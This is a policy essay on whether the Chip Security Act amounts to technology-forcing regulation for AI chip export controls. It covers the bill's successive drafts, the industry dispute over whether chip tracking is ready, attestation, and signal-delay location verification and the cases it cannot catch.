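# Technology-forcing regulation as a case for requiring AI chip security features before they are proven

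## What technology forcing is and why it is invoked for AI chips

Technology forcing means setting a legal requirement that existing technology cannot meet, so that industry has to develop what is missing. Probably the most famous American example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set emission limits for several industries before any technology existed that could meet them (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2016). The law's best-known product is the catalytic converter in car exhaust systems. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, describe the strategy as a way to make producers bear costs that making or using their product would otherwise impose on other people.

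The same idea now comes up in the debate over whether the law should require security features in AI chips before anyone has shown that they work. The United States restricts exports of the processors used to train and run AI, but smugglers get around the restrictions. A number of lawmakers and researchers want the chips themselves to contain features that would reveal smuggling or make it pointless. Some of these features need little more than new software, according to their advocates, but others exist only as designs.

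Most regulation requires less than technology forcing does. Under a rule based on the best available technology, the regulator picks the best equipment already on the market and makes everyone install it. Such rules spread good equipment but do little to encourage the development of better equipment. In theory the standard rises as technology improves, but Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) point out in *Innovation and Technology Policy* that firms generally earn no financial reward for improving it. Firms may even have a reason not to, since a company that shows the regulator a better but more expensive device could then be required to install it. A technology-forcing rule tries to solve this problem by setting the requirement first, so that the deadline gives firms a reason to develop the technology.

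The Chip Security Act, a bill on chip tracking, is closer to the ordinary type of regulation, because the committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) asks for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence package.

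### Performance standards and design standards

A performance standard fixes a result and leaves the means to the regulated firm. The American rule on protecting people in car crashes is one. A test car carrying a dummy hits a barrier at 30 miles an hour, and the car passes if the dummy escapes certain injuries; how the manufacturer achieves that is its own affair. A design standard prescribes a particular device or method. A rule that every front seat must have a seat belt is a design standard, and a manufacturer with a cleverer idea still has to fit the belt. (Much of the economic literature says "technology standard" for the same thing.)

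Both performance standards and technology standards can force technology. Lee and colleagues explain that a government can demand a level of performance that nobody can yet reach, or it can require a half-developed device that experts believe will work once perfected. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, advises using technology standards where polluters have few options, because the regulator needs good information on each firm's options and their costs. A performance standard requires less of this information, but the regulator must still judge how far the industry can go.

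A performance standard can amount to a design standard if it is drafted with one prototype in mind. The crash rule came close to being a design standard, because in 1969 Transportation Secretary John Volpe let the industry know that he wanted airbags. For chips, requiring exporters to be able to show which country a chip is in would be a performance standard, while requiring every chip to answer timed signals from a government-approved server would be a design standard, which would fail if that method failed.

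### Why a regulator would demand what does not exist

Technology forcing is partly a response to externalities, the effects of an activity on people who do not control it. *Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment* gives the example of a factory whose pollution imposes a cost on society. A firm that does not bear this cost has no commercial reason to spend money on removing it, and its customers may not pay it to do so either. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that government had to shape the market because individual buyers would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars. Industry tends to spend too little on all kinds of research, and Taylor et al. (2005) note that the shortfall is worse for environmental technology. More generally, Hart (2018) writes that environmental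 regulation usually makes businesses do what market forces alone would not.

Chips fit this pattern, though imperfectly. A lawful data centre gains little from a feature meant to catch other people's smuggling, and the chipmaker is paid wherever the chip ends up. But the overlap with what buyers want is larger than it was for cars. Leading AI developers want better protection against the theft of their models, and much of the same hardware security research would serve both purposes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development (2025)* suggests that exporters might also welcome an easy way to show that their chips stayed put, if it reduced their paperwork.

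Technology forcing is also a response to firms knowing more than regulators about what is possible. Hueth and Melkonyan, in *Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation*, start their analysis from a firm that understands the technical possibilities for controlling its pollution better than the regulator does. If an official asks whether a cleaner process is possible, such a firm has good reason to say no, and the official can't easily check. The firm loses nothing by claiming it is impossible as long as the official accepts the claim. A binding deadline forces a bluffing firm to develop the process, though if the firm was honest, the regulator learns this at greater expense.

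Something like this may have happened with chip tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members include the leading AI chipmaker Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that the company could of course track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) and Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) both summarise the interview. The evidence is thin, because Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, he says that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. Nor do the two positions strictly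 conflict, since the trade group also speaks for members that may be less able than Nvidia. But the episode illustrates fairly well the difficulty of writing a rule when the people who know what is feasible have a stake in it.

The objection that a technology is unproven can also become circular. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argues that trade associations oppose deploying location checks and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason for doubt. The criticism has merit, but it doesn't justify a mandate for all chips, because a trial on a few thousand would provide the missing deployment evidence.

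However, a regulator who cannot tell whether a firm is bluffing also cannot tell how hard to push. Lee and colleagues regard technology forcing as generally successful at driving innovation, but warn that regulators have to understand the technology and assess the industry's capacity to innovate, or the rule may produce something that is needlessly expensive or does not meet the goal. Carnegie Mellon University describes a game-theory model of firms deciding whether to develop a green technology, in which strict regulation could hinder the development of new technology, while rules that took account of how many firms were able to comply gave a better incentive.

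### AI chips, export controls and diversion

AI chips are processors specialised for the large volumes of arithmetic that machine learning needs. Companies install thousands of them in data centres to train and run models. American officials worry that hostile states or groups could use AI systems built with these chips for military purposes, cyberattacks, mass surveillance or designing biological weapons. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A year later it tightened the restrictions and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries that it suspected of passing chips on.

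The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, decides on licences and keeps the Entity List, a list of blacklisted organisations that exporters check their buyers against. Its reach has kept growing. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a rule effective 19 November 2026 requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China. Under that rule, a chip can be at its declared location and still raise an export-control concern because of who uses it remotely.

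Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that the export licence does not allow. It usually begins with a lawful sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes one reported case involving 2,400 chips. The smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy the chips through a reseller, put them in a Malaysian data centre for inspectors to see, and then sent them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to create, while investigators may need years to uncover what it did and add it to the list of restricted companies.

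Nobody has a firm count of smuggled chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. In an October 2026 statement quoted by Infobae, Nvidia called the diversion found by authorities and the press insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. Both have an interest in the claims they make, and the lack of a better count is part of the problem. According to CNAS, neither exporters nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds a chip after export, which is why the controls fall on harmless and harmful buyers alike. Ansari (2026) makes a similar point from the engineering side in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, noting that the controls depend on checking end use after the sale and detecting diversion through third countries but provide no means of doing either.

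### Hardware-enabled mechanisms and attestation

The proposed remedy is hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) that report on or limit the chip's use. They are common in other products. iPhones use them to block unauthorised applications, and many video games use them to catch cheats. On an AI chip, a mechanism might report the chip's approximate location, cap how many chips can work together at high speed, or stop the chip when a paid-for or permitted amount of computation runs out.

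Most of these proposals rest on attestation, in which a chip proves its identity or state using a secret key stored inside it. Usually, the manufacturer puts a unique secret key in each chip and keeps the matching public key. To check a chip, a verifier sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, often together with a record of the firmware it is running, and the verifier tests the signature against the public key. Because the number is new each time, an old reply can't be reused. Nvidia already sells this function to customers who want assurance that nobody has tampered with the machines processing their data. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a location scheme in which a server at a known place requests such a reply and times it.

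The signature shows that the secret key was used, but not that the key is still inside the original chip, so anyone who extracts the key can answer from any machine. CNAS warns that manufacturers do not typically design commercial mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness, from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative", and finds that the ones most needed to verify an international treaty are the least mature. He proposes research investment to close that gap. CNAS would also have government fund the work, and would exempt chips with good security features from new export restrictions. It cautions that rushing out untested mechanisms could create a trade-off between security and usability. Both proposals differ from technology forcing because government would fund or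 reward the invention first and legislate later.

### When someone wants the device to fail

A carmaker required to cut exhaust emissions has to solve problems of chemistry and cost. These problems don't adapt to the solution, so a converter that works in the laboratory has a fair chance of working on the road a year later. A chipmaker building a security feature has to solve problems of chemistry and cost too, but it also faces determined adversaries. These are people, firms or states with the money, skill and motive to defeat the feature, and they often have the chip in their possession. It is unclear how much of the case for technology forcing still holds when such adversaries are involved.

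How relevant a precedent is to chips therefore depends on whether the technology eventually arrived, and also on who must comply, who gains from defeating the device, how the regulator measures compliance, and what happens if the device is not ready.

Technology-forcing rules usually bind manufacturers, because manufacturers are few and easy to find. With car emissions, carmakers also made the product that did the harm. A chip mandate would bind designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel, but it would target the conduct of resellers and shell companies abroad, which it would not bind.

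The effort put into defeating the device depends on who would gain from it. Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups, and states, and argues that no chip has to withstand all of them. He proposes tamper evidence, modeled on international nuclear inspections, so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. This is less demanding than preventing tampering, but it assumes that inspectors will have access to the chips.

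Compliance was comparatively easy to measure for cars. The 1970 emission targets came to 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, which a laboratory could check, and the crash rule could be tested with dummies. Security has no equivalent measurement, because a test covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. Ansari gives the example of software that tries to recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use. It reached 95% accuracy where operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

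Legislators often include a suspension clause, which lets an agency delay or waive a requirement if the technology is not ready. The clause protects the public from an impossible rule, but it also gives firms a reason to argue that the rule is impossible. Around 1970, the same American carmakers came under two technology-forcing programmes, one for emissions and one for crash protection, and the emissions programme went considerably better. Gerard and Lave, in an earlier study that Lee and colleagues discuss, attribute this largely to credibility, because the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines while the Environmental Protection Agency depended on Congress for delay. Lee and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, since it assumes that both technologies were equally within the industry's reach and overlooks the work that carmakers and their suppliers had to do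 together. For AI chips, if the deadline passes and the required feature does not work, the government must either stop lawful exports or let chips leave without it. A chipmaker that expects a waiver has little reason to hurry.

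## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over whether chip tracking is ready

The Chip Security Act would require American AI chips sold abroad to come with a way to check that they haven't been smuggled to countries such as China. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced it in May 2025 as S. 1705. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, on 15 May. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven cosponsors for the House bill, three Republicans and four Democrats. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification, which means any technical or physical check that an exported chip is where it is authorized to be.

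Members of Congress have rewritten the bill several times, and most of the changes gave exporters more time or more ways to comply. The wording determines whether the law would force anyone to develop new technology.

### Four versions of the bill

The original House text, which appears in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to make exporters put a location check on every covered chip. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), proposed at the end of August 2025, allowed a year. The amendment was clearly a working draft. One bracketed note reads "What is the record that is required to be maintained?", and Commerce would have had to report on its study of improvements a year before the study was due.

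The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version of the act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the trigger was a criminal case in which prosecutors had just charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Committee chairman Brian Mast argued that a country exporting such chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). On 28 June Huizenga offered a longer version for the House defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

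| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, with a study due after 210 days |
| What the mechanism must do | Implement location verification | Permit location verification | Show reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern | Same as March |
| Limit on the duty | Techniques "feasible and appropriate" at enactment | Same limit | Same limit, and "to the maximum extent practicable" | Same limit, and only as far as the study's recommendations allow |
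| What counts as compliance | Software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism on the chip | Audits, a US company's certification, timed signals, other approved methods | Periodic audits, timed signals and other options | Much the same list as August |
| Later additions | Study within one year; Commerce must require what it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce must require the improvements it identifies | Study within two years; Commerce may require improvements | Same as March |
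| Waiver | None | Available if controls on foreign-made chips prove insufficient | Available if the rules threaten US competitiveness | Available on three conditions, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The May 2025 bill required exporters to have each chip "outfitted with" a mechanism, wording that excluded audits. In August, Huizenga changed this to "secured by" and listed on-site audits and inventories among the acceptable mechanisms. Under the new text, an exporter could comply without adding anything to the chip.

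The other options on the list are a US company's confirmation that it still has all its chips, timed signals between a chip and a trusted server, and anything else that Commerce finds convincing. The June text calls the company's confirmation an attestation, which here means a statement by a firm and does not involve a chip's secret key. Huizenga also extended the attestation option to any entity that Commerce considers reliable. But its condition about keeping continuous control of the chips mentions only American firms and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign company would have to show.

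Rehman points out that the committee text calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be surprise ones, and that operators who know when an inspector is coming can move chips beforehand. Nuclear inspections include unannounced visits for this reason. Audits can also come too late. In the Malaysian case, a smuggler showed 2,400 chips to inspectors and then shipped them to China. A second audit would have found the chips missing, but only once they were in China and probably after the shell company had closed. Commerce could address some of this by requiring surprise visits in its regulations, since the word "periodic" does not rule them out.

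The requirement for what a mechanism must establish also changed, from verifying a chip's location in 2025 to reliably checking whether it has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" in the 2026 texts. The June amendment defines such a destination as a country under a US arms embargo or one that Commerce adds. If a chip licensed for Malaysia turns up in a neighbouring country that is not on the list, the move may well break the licence, but the mechanism meets the requirement if it shows that the chip isn't in China. This weakens enforcement, because smugglers usually route chips through third countries. But a check that only has to rule out China can be much cruder than one that has to confirm an address, so it is easier to build.

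The reporting duty changed in a similar way. Under the May 2025 bill, licence holders had to tell Commerce promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. The March 2026 text was stricter in one respect, because it required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of a country of concern. That would have covered a chip that stopped responding, once its owner had had reasonable time to repair the fault. In June Huizenga changed the wording so that the final rule "may include" this reporting requirement. Commerce could now write a rule that does not require failed checks to be reported to BIS.

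### Where the bill stands

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. A vote to begin debate in the Senate had failed on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By November the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales and the Match Act on chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep those provisions in the final text. The Trump administration had given lawmakers technical comments on the Match Act but had not endorsed the measures.

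In the latest news, from 4 December 2026, Eastland reported that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the three bills needed to join the final defence package, and that the bills had changed little. Both claims come from people who spoke anonymously about private negotiations. Congress had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. But the defence bill has passed every year for half a century, and the Chip Security Act has already passed the stage at which lobbying usually gets such additions removed. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, got negotiators to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying its chips.

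Eastland describes the mandate as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". If that is accurate, a reliable count of the chips would be enough to comply.

### Whether the bill would force technology

No version of the Act's initial requirement is technology-forcing. Every version, including the May 2025 one with its 180-day deadline, limits the requirement to techniques that are feasible at enactment. That deadline would have rushed known techniques into use without making industry invent new ones. The limit also means that if a better technique appeared six months after enactment, Commerce could not use this provision to require it.

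Still, a technique can be feasible without being in use. If Commerce judged location software feasible because it had worked in a demonstration, the law would push a prototype into production. That would be a mild kind of technology forcing under Lee and colleagues' account, which includes requiring a half-developed device that experts expect to work. Commerce decides what is feasible and which mechanisms to accept. The June amendment lets it set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could insist on timed signals where smuggling is common and accept audits elsewhere. But companies don't have to develop anything new as long as audits are enough to comply.

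The provisions on later additions come closer to forcing technology. Under the May 2025 bill, Commerce had a year to study what else a chip should contain. The study had to cover ways to prevent tampering, ways to change how an illicitly acquired chip functions, and workload verification, which means checking what a chip is being used to compute. Commerce then had another two years, or three years from enactment, to require any additions it found appropriate. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer, so a chipmaker would have had good reason to start work before the study ended. Commerce could have found no additions appropriate, but a chipmaker could not have counted on that.

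Huizenga's August 2025 draft dropped workload verification and the altering of smuggled chips from the list of things to study. It kept the duty to act and tightened it slightly, requiring Commerce to mandate any improvement it identified. The bigger change came in March 2026, when "shall" became "may". Rehman notes this and calculates that in the worst case, better mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passes. That may be too optimistic, since Commerce could choose never to require them. The June text also seems to put a time limit on the power. Commerce "may, not later than two years after" finishing its assessment, require the improvements. Read literally, this means Commerce loses the option after two years, although it must repeat the assessment each year for three years.

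A chipmaker deciding whether to spend money on tamper resistance has to predict what Commerce is likely to find appropriate. Under the version that gives Commerce a discretionary power rather than a duty, the chipmaker also has to predict whether a future Commerce Secretary will want to fight the industry, and it can reasonably bet that the Secretary won't.

The 2026 texts do more to encourage development by other means. Under the June amendment, Commerce must identify promising research directions, develop incentives for companies to adopt improved mechanisms, and recommend whether chips with such mechanisms should face looser export controls. This resembles the proposals from CNAS and Ansari to fund or reward invention first. The deployment requirement applies to mechanisms that already exist, while the rewards are meant to encourage the development of new ones.

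The June amendment also narrows what the later additions could contain. It does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, or any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. Tamper-resistant packaging is not a location check, so it could in principle still become mandatory. A mechanism for disabling smuggled chips, which the May 2025 bill told Commerce to study, looks much harder to require under the amendment.

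None of the waivers is a suspension clause in the usual sense, because they depend on foreign competition rather than on whether the technology is ready. As of August 2025, Commerce could waive the requirements only after extending US export controls to foreign-made chips and finding that this had not solved the problem. The June 2026 amendment allows a waiver only if the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, they are inconsistent with national security, and Commerce's other export powers have proved insufficient. The law has no suspension clause tied to readiness because it requires only what is feasible.

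None of these drafts uses the phrase "technology forcing", and neither does the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which defends the bill at length. Its main claim is that the technology already works, so it does not need to argue that a deadline will bring the technology into existence. In a statement that Ripon Advance quotes, Huizenga says the bill works by "scaling up best security practices and encouraging innovative technologies". The bill makes the scaling up mandatory but leaves most of the encouragement voluntary.

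### The argument over readiness

In July 2025, industry bodies including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill. They called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, Transformer reported. They warned that the law could cost too much and still miss its goals.

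The complaint about timing applies only to features that need a chip redesign. For those, it had some force when the deadline was 180 days, because redesigning a chip takes a long time. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, its processors already contain the necessary encryption key. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a working system could take as little as six months. It puts the firmware update at perhaps less than a million dollars and expects to need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for this industry. These figures come from people who favour the policy, and nobody has yet tested them by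 building the whole system, so they could easily be too low. But they would have to be far too low for cost to become the main objection.

Nvidia once called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund treats this as an admission that settles the matter, but a technique that a company could develop isn't necessarily feasible on the day the law passes. The working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips are better evidence for the Action Fund's position. Nvidia has since weakened the industry's case further by announcing, at the end of November 2026, that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must install its tracking software. This shows that tracking a cooperative customer's chips is feasible, but it is little evidence that tracking would work on an uncooperative customer.

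Trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act took effect. The Action Fund calls this demand a Catch-22, since the same associations oppose deployment. It adds that chips continue to reach adversaries in the meantime, and quotes David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling.

Some of the evidence the associations want does depend on scale. If one chip in a thousand wrongly failed a check, a fleet of a million chips would produce a thousand false alarms per round of checks, and BIS has very few people to look into them. A limited trial would measure the error rate well enough to predict the number of false alarms.

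Neither a trial nor a global rollout would show much about how well the system resists smugglers, though. Smugglers have no reason to attack a pilot, and if they found a weakness they would keep quiet until it was worth using. The way to find such weaknesses is to pay skilled people to attack the system, which is quicker than global validation and doesn't require anyone's chips to leave the country. The industry's test therefore doesn't answer the most important question, whether the system can withstand smugglers, and neither do the supporters' prototypes.

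The June 2026 amendment would give the industry the review it wanted, but on a fixed schedule that starts at enactment. Commerce would begin a feasibility study that day, consult chipmakers and security experts, and report to Congress within 210 days. It would propose regulations by day 270 and issue the final rule within a year. This is a sensible answer to the Catch-22, because the study can't postpone the requirement indefinitely. But the schedule is tight, with about three months to turn the proposal into a final rule, and the mechanisms themselves are due by the same date as the rule that specifies them. The requirement would also apply only as far as it is consistent with the study's recommendations, so if Commerce recommended audits, the law would require audits.

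The order of the studies is a more serious problem. Commerce has to estimate what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale, which is probably the most useful thing it could find out, but only in the later assessment of improvements, due two years after enactment. The initial study has to cover feasibility, cost and whether the mechanisms would effectively detect smuggling, but it isn't explicitly required to estimate the cost of an attack. Exporters could therefore use a mechanism for a year before the government knows how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat it.

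Opponents also worry that location checks would create security holes in the chips. The Action Fund replies that the checks would use the attestation function that Nvidia already sells, need no new hardware and run separately from the customer's computations. This shows that location checks don't need a backdoor, but not that the risk is zero, because attackers can probe any new software that answers messages from outside. The drafters seem to have accepted that some risk remains. Under the August 2025 text, the bill could not be read as requiring mechanisms that "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and by June 2026 the phrase had become "meaningfully undermine". The bill leaves the analysis of new vulnerabilities, like the estimate of what an attack would cost, to the later assessment.

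The Action Fund overstates its case on two points of law. It claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors, but the provision it quotes says only that the Act may not be construed as requiring mechanisms such as a kill switch. The provision leaves Commerce's other powers unchanged, and the June text states that it does not limit Commerce's other enforcement authority. The Action Fund also says that companies would keep the data unless there was a problem to report, but every draft lets Commerce verify the location of exported chips itself and keep a record of where each one is and who is using it. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because it could help to verify a future treaty. Even if it stays optional, foreign customers may not be reassured.

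The industry's remaining argument is about trust. If governments abroad see American chips as surveillance devices, some may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and a tracking rule wouldn't cover chips that America didn't sell. Chinese authorities have already raised questions about the security of Nvidia's processors. According to Transformer, Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale in 2025, which limits how many buyers could switch. The Action Fund argues that tracking would help exports overall, because a government that can't tell where chips go has to restrict sales to any country where smuggling is a risk. Countries that can't buy enough American chips also have reason to look to China. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the government relaxing the controls once tracking is in place, and the bill only requires Commerce to recommend whether to do so.

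The bill's flexibility about verification methods answers one practical objection. Trade associations pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks, so no server could send their chips a signal. Audits and company certifications solve this problem, as the Action Fund says. But unless Commerce is careful about who gets that option, a smuggler posing as a secure facility could ask for an audit instead of a timed signal.

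### How many chips are at stake

The harm from waiting depends on how much smuggling there is. The Action Fund's estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 implies a value of roughly $36,000 to $50,000 a chip. The Action Fund gives no range for the number of chips, which makes its estimate look more certain than any count of a hidden trade can be.

Other evidence suggests that the figure is at least the right order of magnitude. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months, a rate of $4 billion a year. The New York Times reported that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold H100s. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. If that is right, fourteen of the largest shipments would account for the entire estimate, and missing or double-counting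 a few of them would change it considerably. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion, but by October 2026 the company was calling the known cases insignificant.

Uncertainty about how many chips are smuggled makes the bill's value hard to estimate. Catching half of 140,000 chips would be a major success, but catching half of 10,000 might not justify the trouble. It will also make the law hard to judge afterwards. The June amendment calls for annual assessments of how mechanisms might improve the detection of smuggling, but it does not require them to estimate how many chips smugglers currently move. The nearest thing to a count would be the optional record of each chip's location and user.

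## Checking a chip's location by signal delay, and whom it can catch

Delay-based location verification uses the time a chip takes to return an authenticated reply to a known server to set an upper limit on the distance between them. It is the "timed signals" option in the Chip Security Act. Because no signal travels faster than light, an owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than a signal could cover the distance.

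Other ways of finding a chip are more precise but easier to fool. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares them. GPS can place a device to within about three metres, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and they are easy to fake. Internet addresses and phone masts are also easy to manipulate. Timing is much less precise, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, but it doesn't rely on the chip's own report of its position.

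### How the timing works

The organisation running the check first places servers, called landmarks, in data centres at known locations. The landmarks time signals between one another to measure how delay relates to distance on the local network. To check a chip, a landmark sends it a challenge, the chip returns a signed attestation, and the landmark records how long the exchange took. Congestion and detours can only add time, so the landmark repeats the measurement and keeps the fastest result. An unsigned implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests 20 repetitions. According to the plan, most AI chips can't run the exchange alone, so the ordinary processor in the same server has to relay the messages without access to the signing key.

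The landmark then works out how far away the chip could possibly be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The delay is divided by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. In fibre-optic cable, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance.

Suppose a chip is licensed for Singapore and there is a landmark (a server at a known location) in the city. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a signal sent there and back through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km and can't be in Shenzhen. Radio and laser links can come closer to light's speed in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which would cut the round trip to about 17 milliseconds. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds therefore rules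 out Shenzhen only if the signal went by fibre.

A cautious regulator could calculate distances using the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, but many chips that are where their owners say they are would then fail the check. IAPS tried this with real network measurements and thought it might happen in more than half of cases. In one of its examples, a signal from a Tokyo data centre takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Osaka, one way. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is about 1,400 km, which just reaches Shanghai, so the check could no longer rule out China. A landmark in Tokyo would fix this.

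Using several landmarks narrows the possible area to where their circles overlap. The unsigned plan cites research that located devices to within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. That is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not Gdansk in Poland from Kaliningrad in Russia, which are about 100 km apart. A signal takes about one millisecond to travel that distance and back, and the last stretch of network before a machine adds more delay than that. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which proposed a similar check for websites, estimated the added delay at about five milliseconds.

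A fast reply proves that something holding the chip's key is near the landmark, but it doesn't show who is using the chip. If a company in Shenzhen rents a chip in Singapore over the internet, the timing stays the same. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that lawmakers questioning Nvidia in December 2026 were worried about remote rental as well as smuggling.

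### Slow replies and silence

A slow reply proves very little about a chip's location. In IAPS's second example, the chip is in Shanghai, and a signal from it takes 24.24 milliseconds to reach Osaka. At that delay, the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, an area that includes both Shanghai and Tokyo, so the check can't show whether the chip is in China.

Chips that are where their owners say they are can also reply slowly, because internet traffic can take indirect routes. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a 356-millisecond reply means the chip could be up to 35,600 km away. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so such a reply doesn't narrow down the chip's location at all.

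IAPS suggests a fixed time limit for replies. If a chip answers too late, regulators cannot rule out that it is in a restricted location. This puts the burden on the owner to pass the check, and it removes most of the benefit of slowing the reply on purpose, since extra delay never makes a chip look closer to the landmark. But the limit also causes false alarms. The unsigned plan would compare measurements over hours or days and flag a chip only when a pattern persists. It is unclear how much this would reduce false alarms, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists them as an open research problem, along with the accuracy achievable in and around the countries subject to controls, where accuracy matters most.

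*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version that reveals less to the landmark, in which the chip times the signals itself and reports only that it is in a permitted area. This might reassure foreign customers, but it requires more trust in the chip.

Chips in a crate or a warehouse can't respond to a location check, so the method can't detect diversion in transit, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) accept in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. This is a serious gap because, according to Transformer, investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit.

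Location checks can still reveal afterwards that chips are missing. If a registry recorded every exported chip and the date by which it should be running, a chip that hadn't responded by then would be overdue. In late 2025 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte shipped servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a customer in Malaysia. A year later Gigabyte confirmed that servers reportedly found in Shanghai were the same units, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. A check due a month after delivery could have flagged the missing chips long before that. But this depends on the registry, which the Chip Security Act leaves optional, and on someone at BIS having time to follow up.

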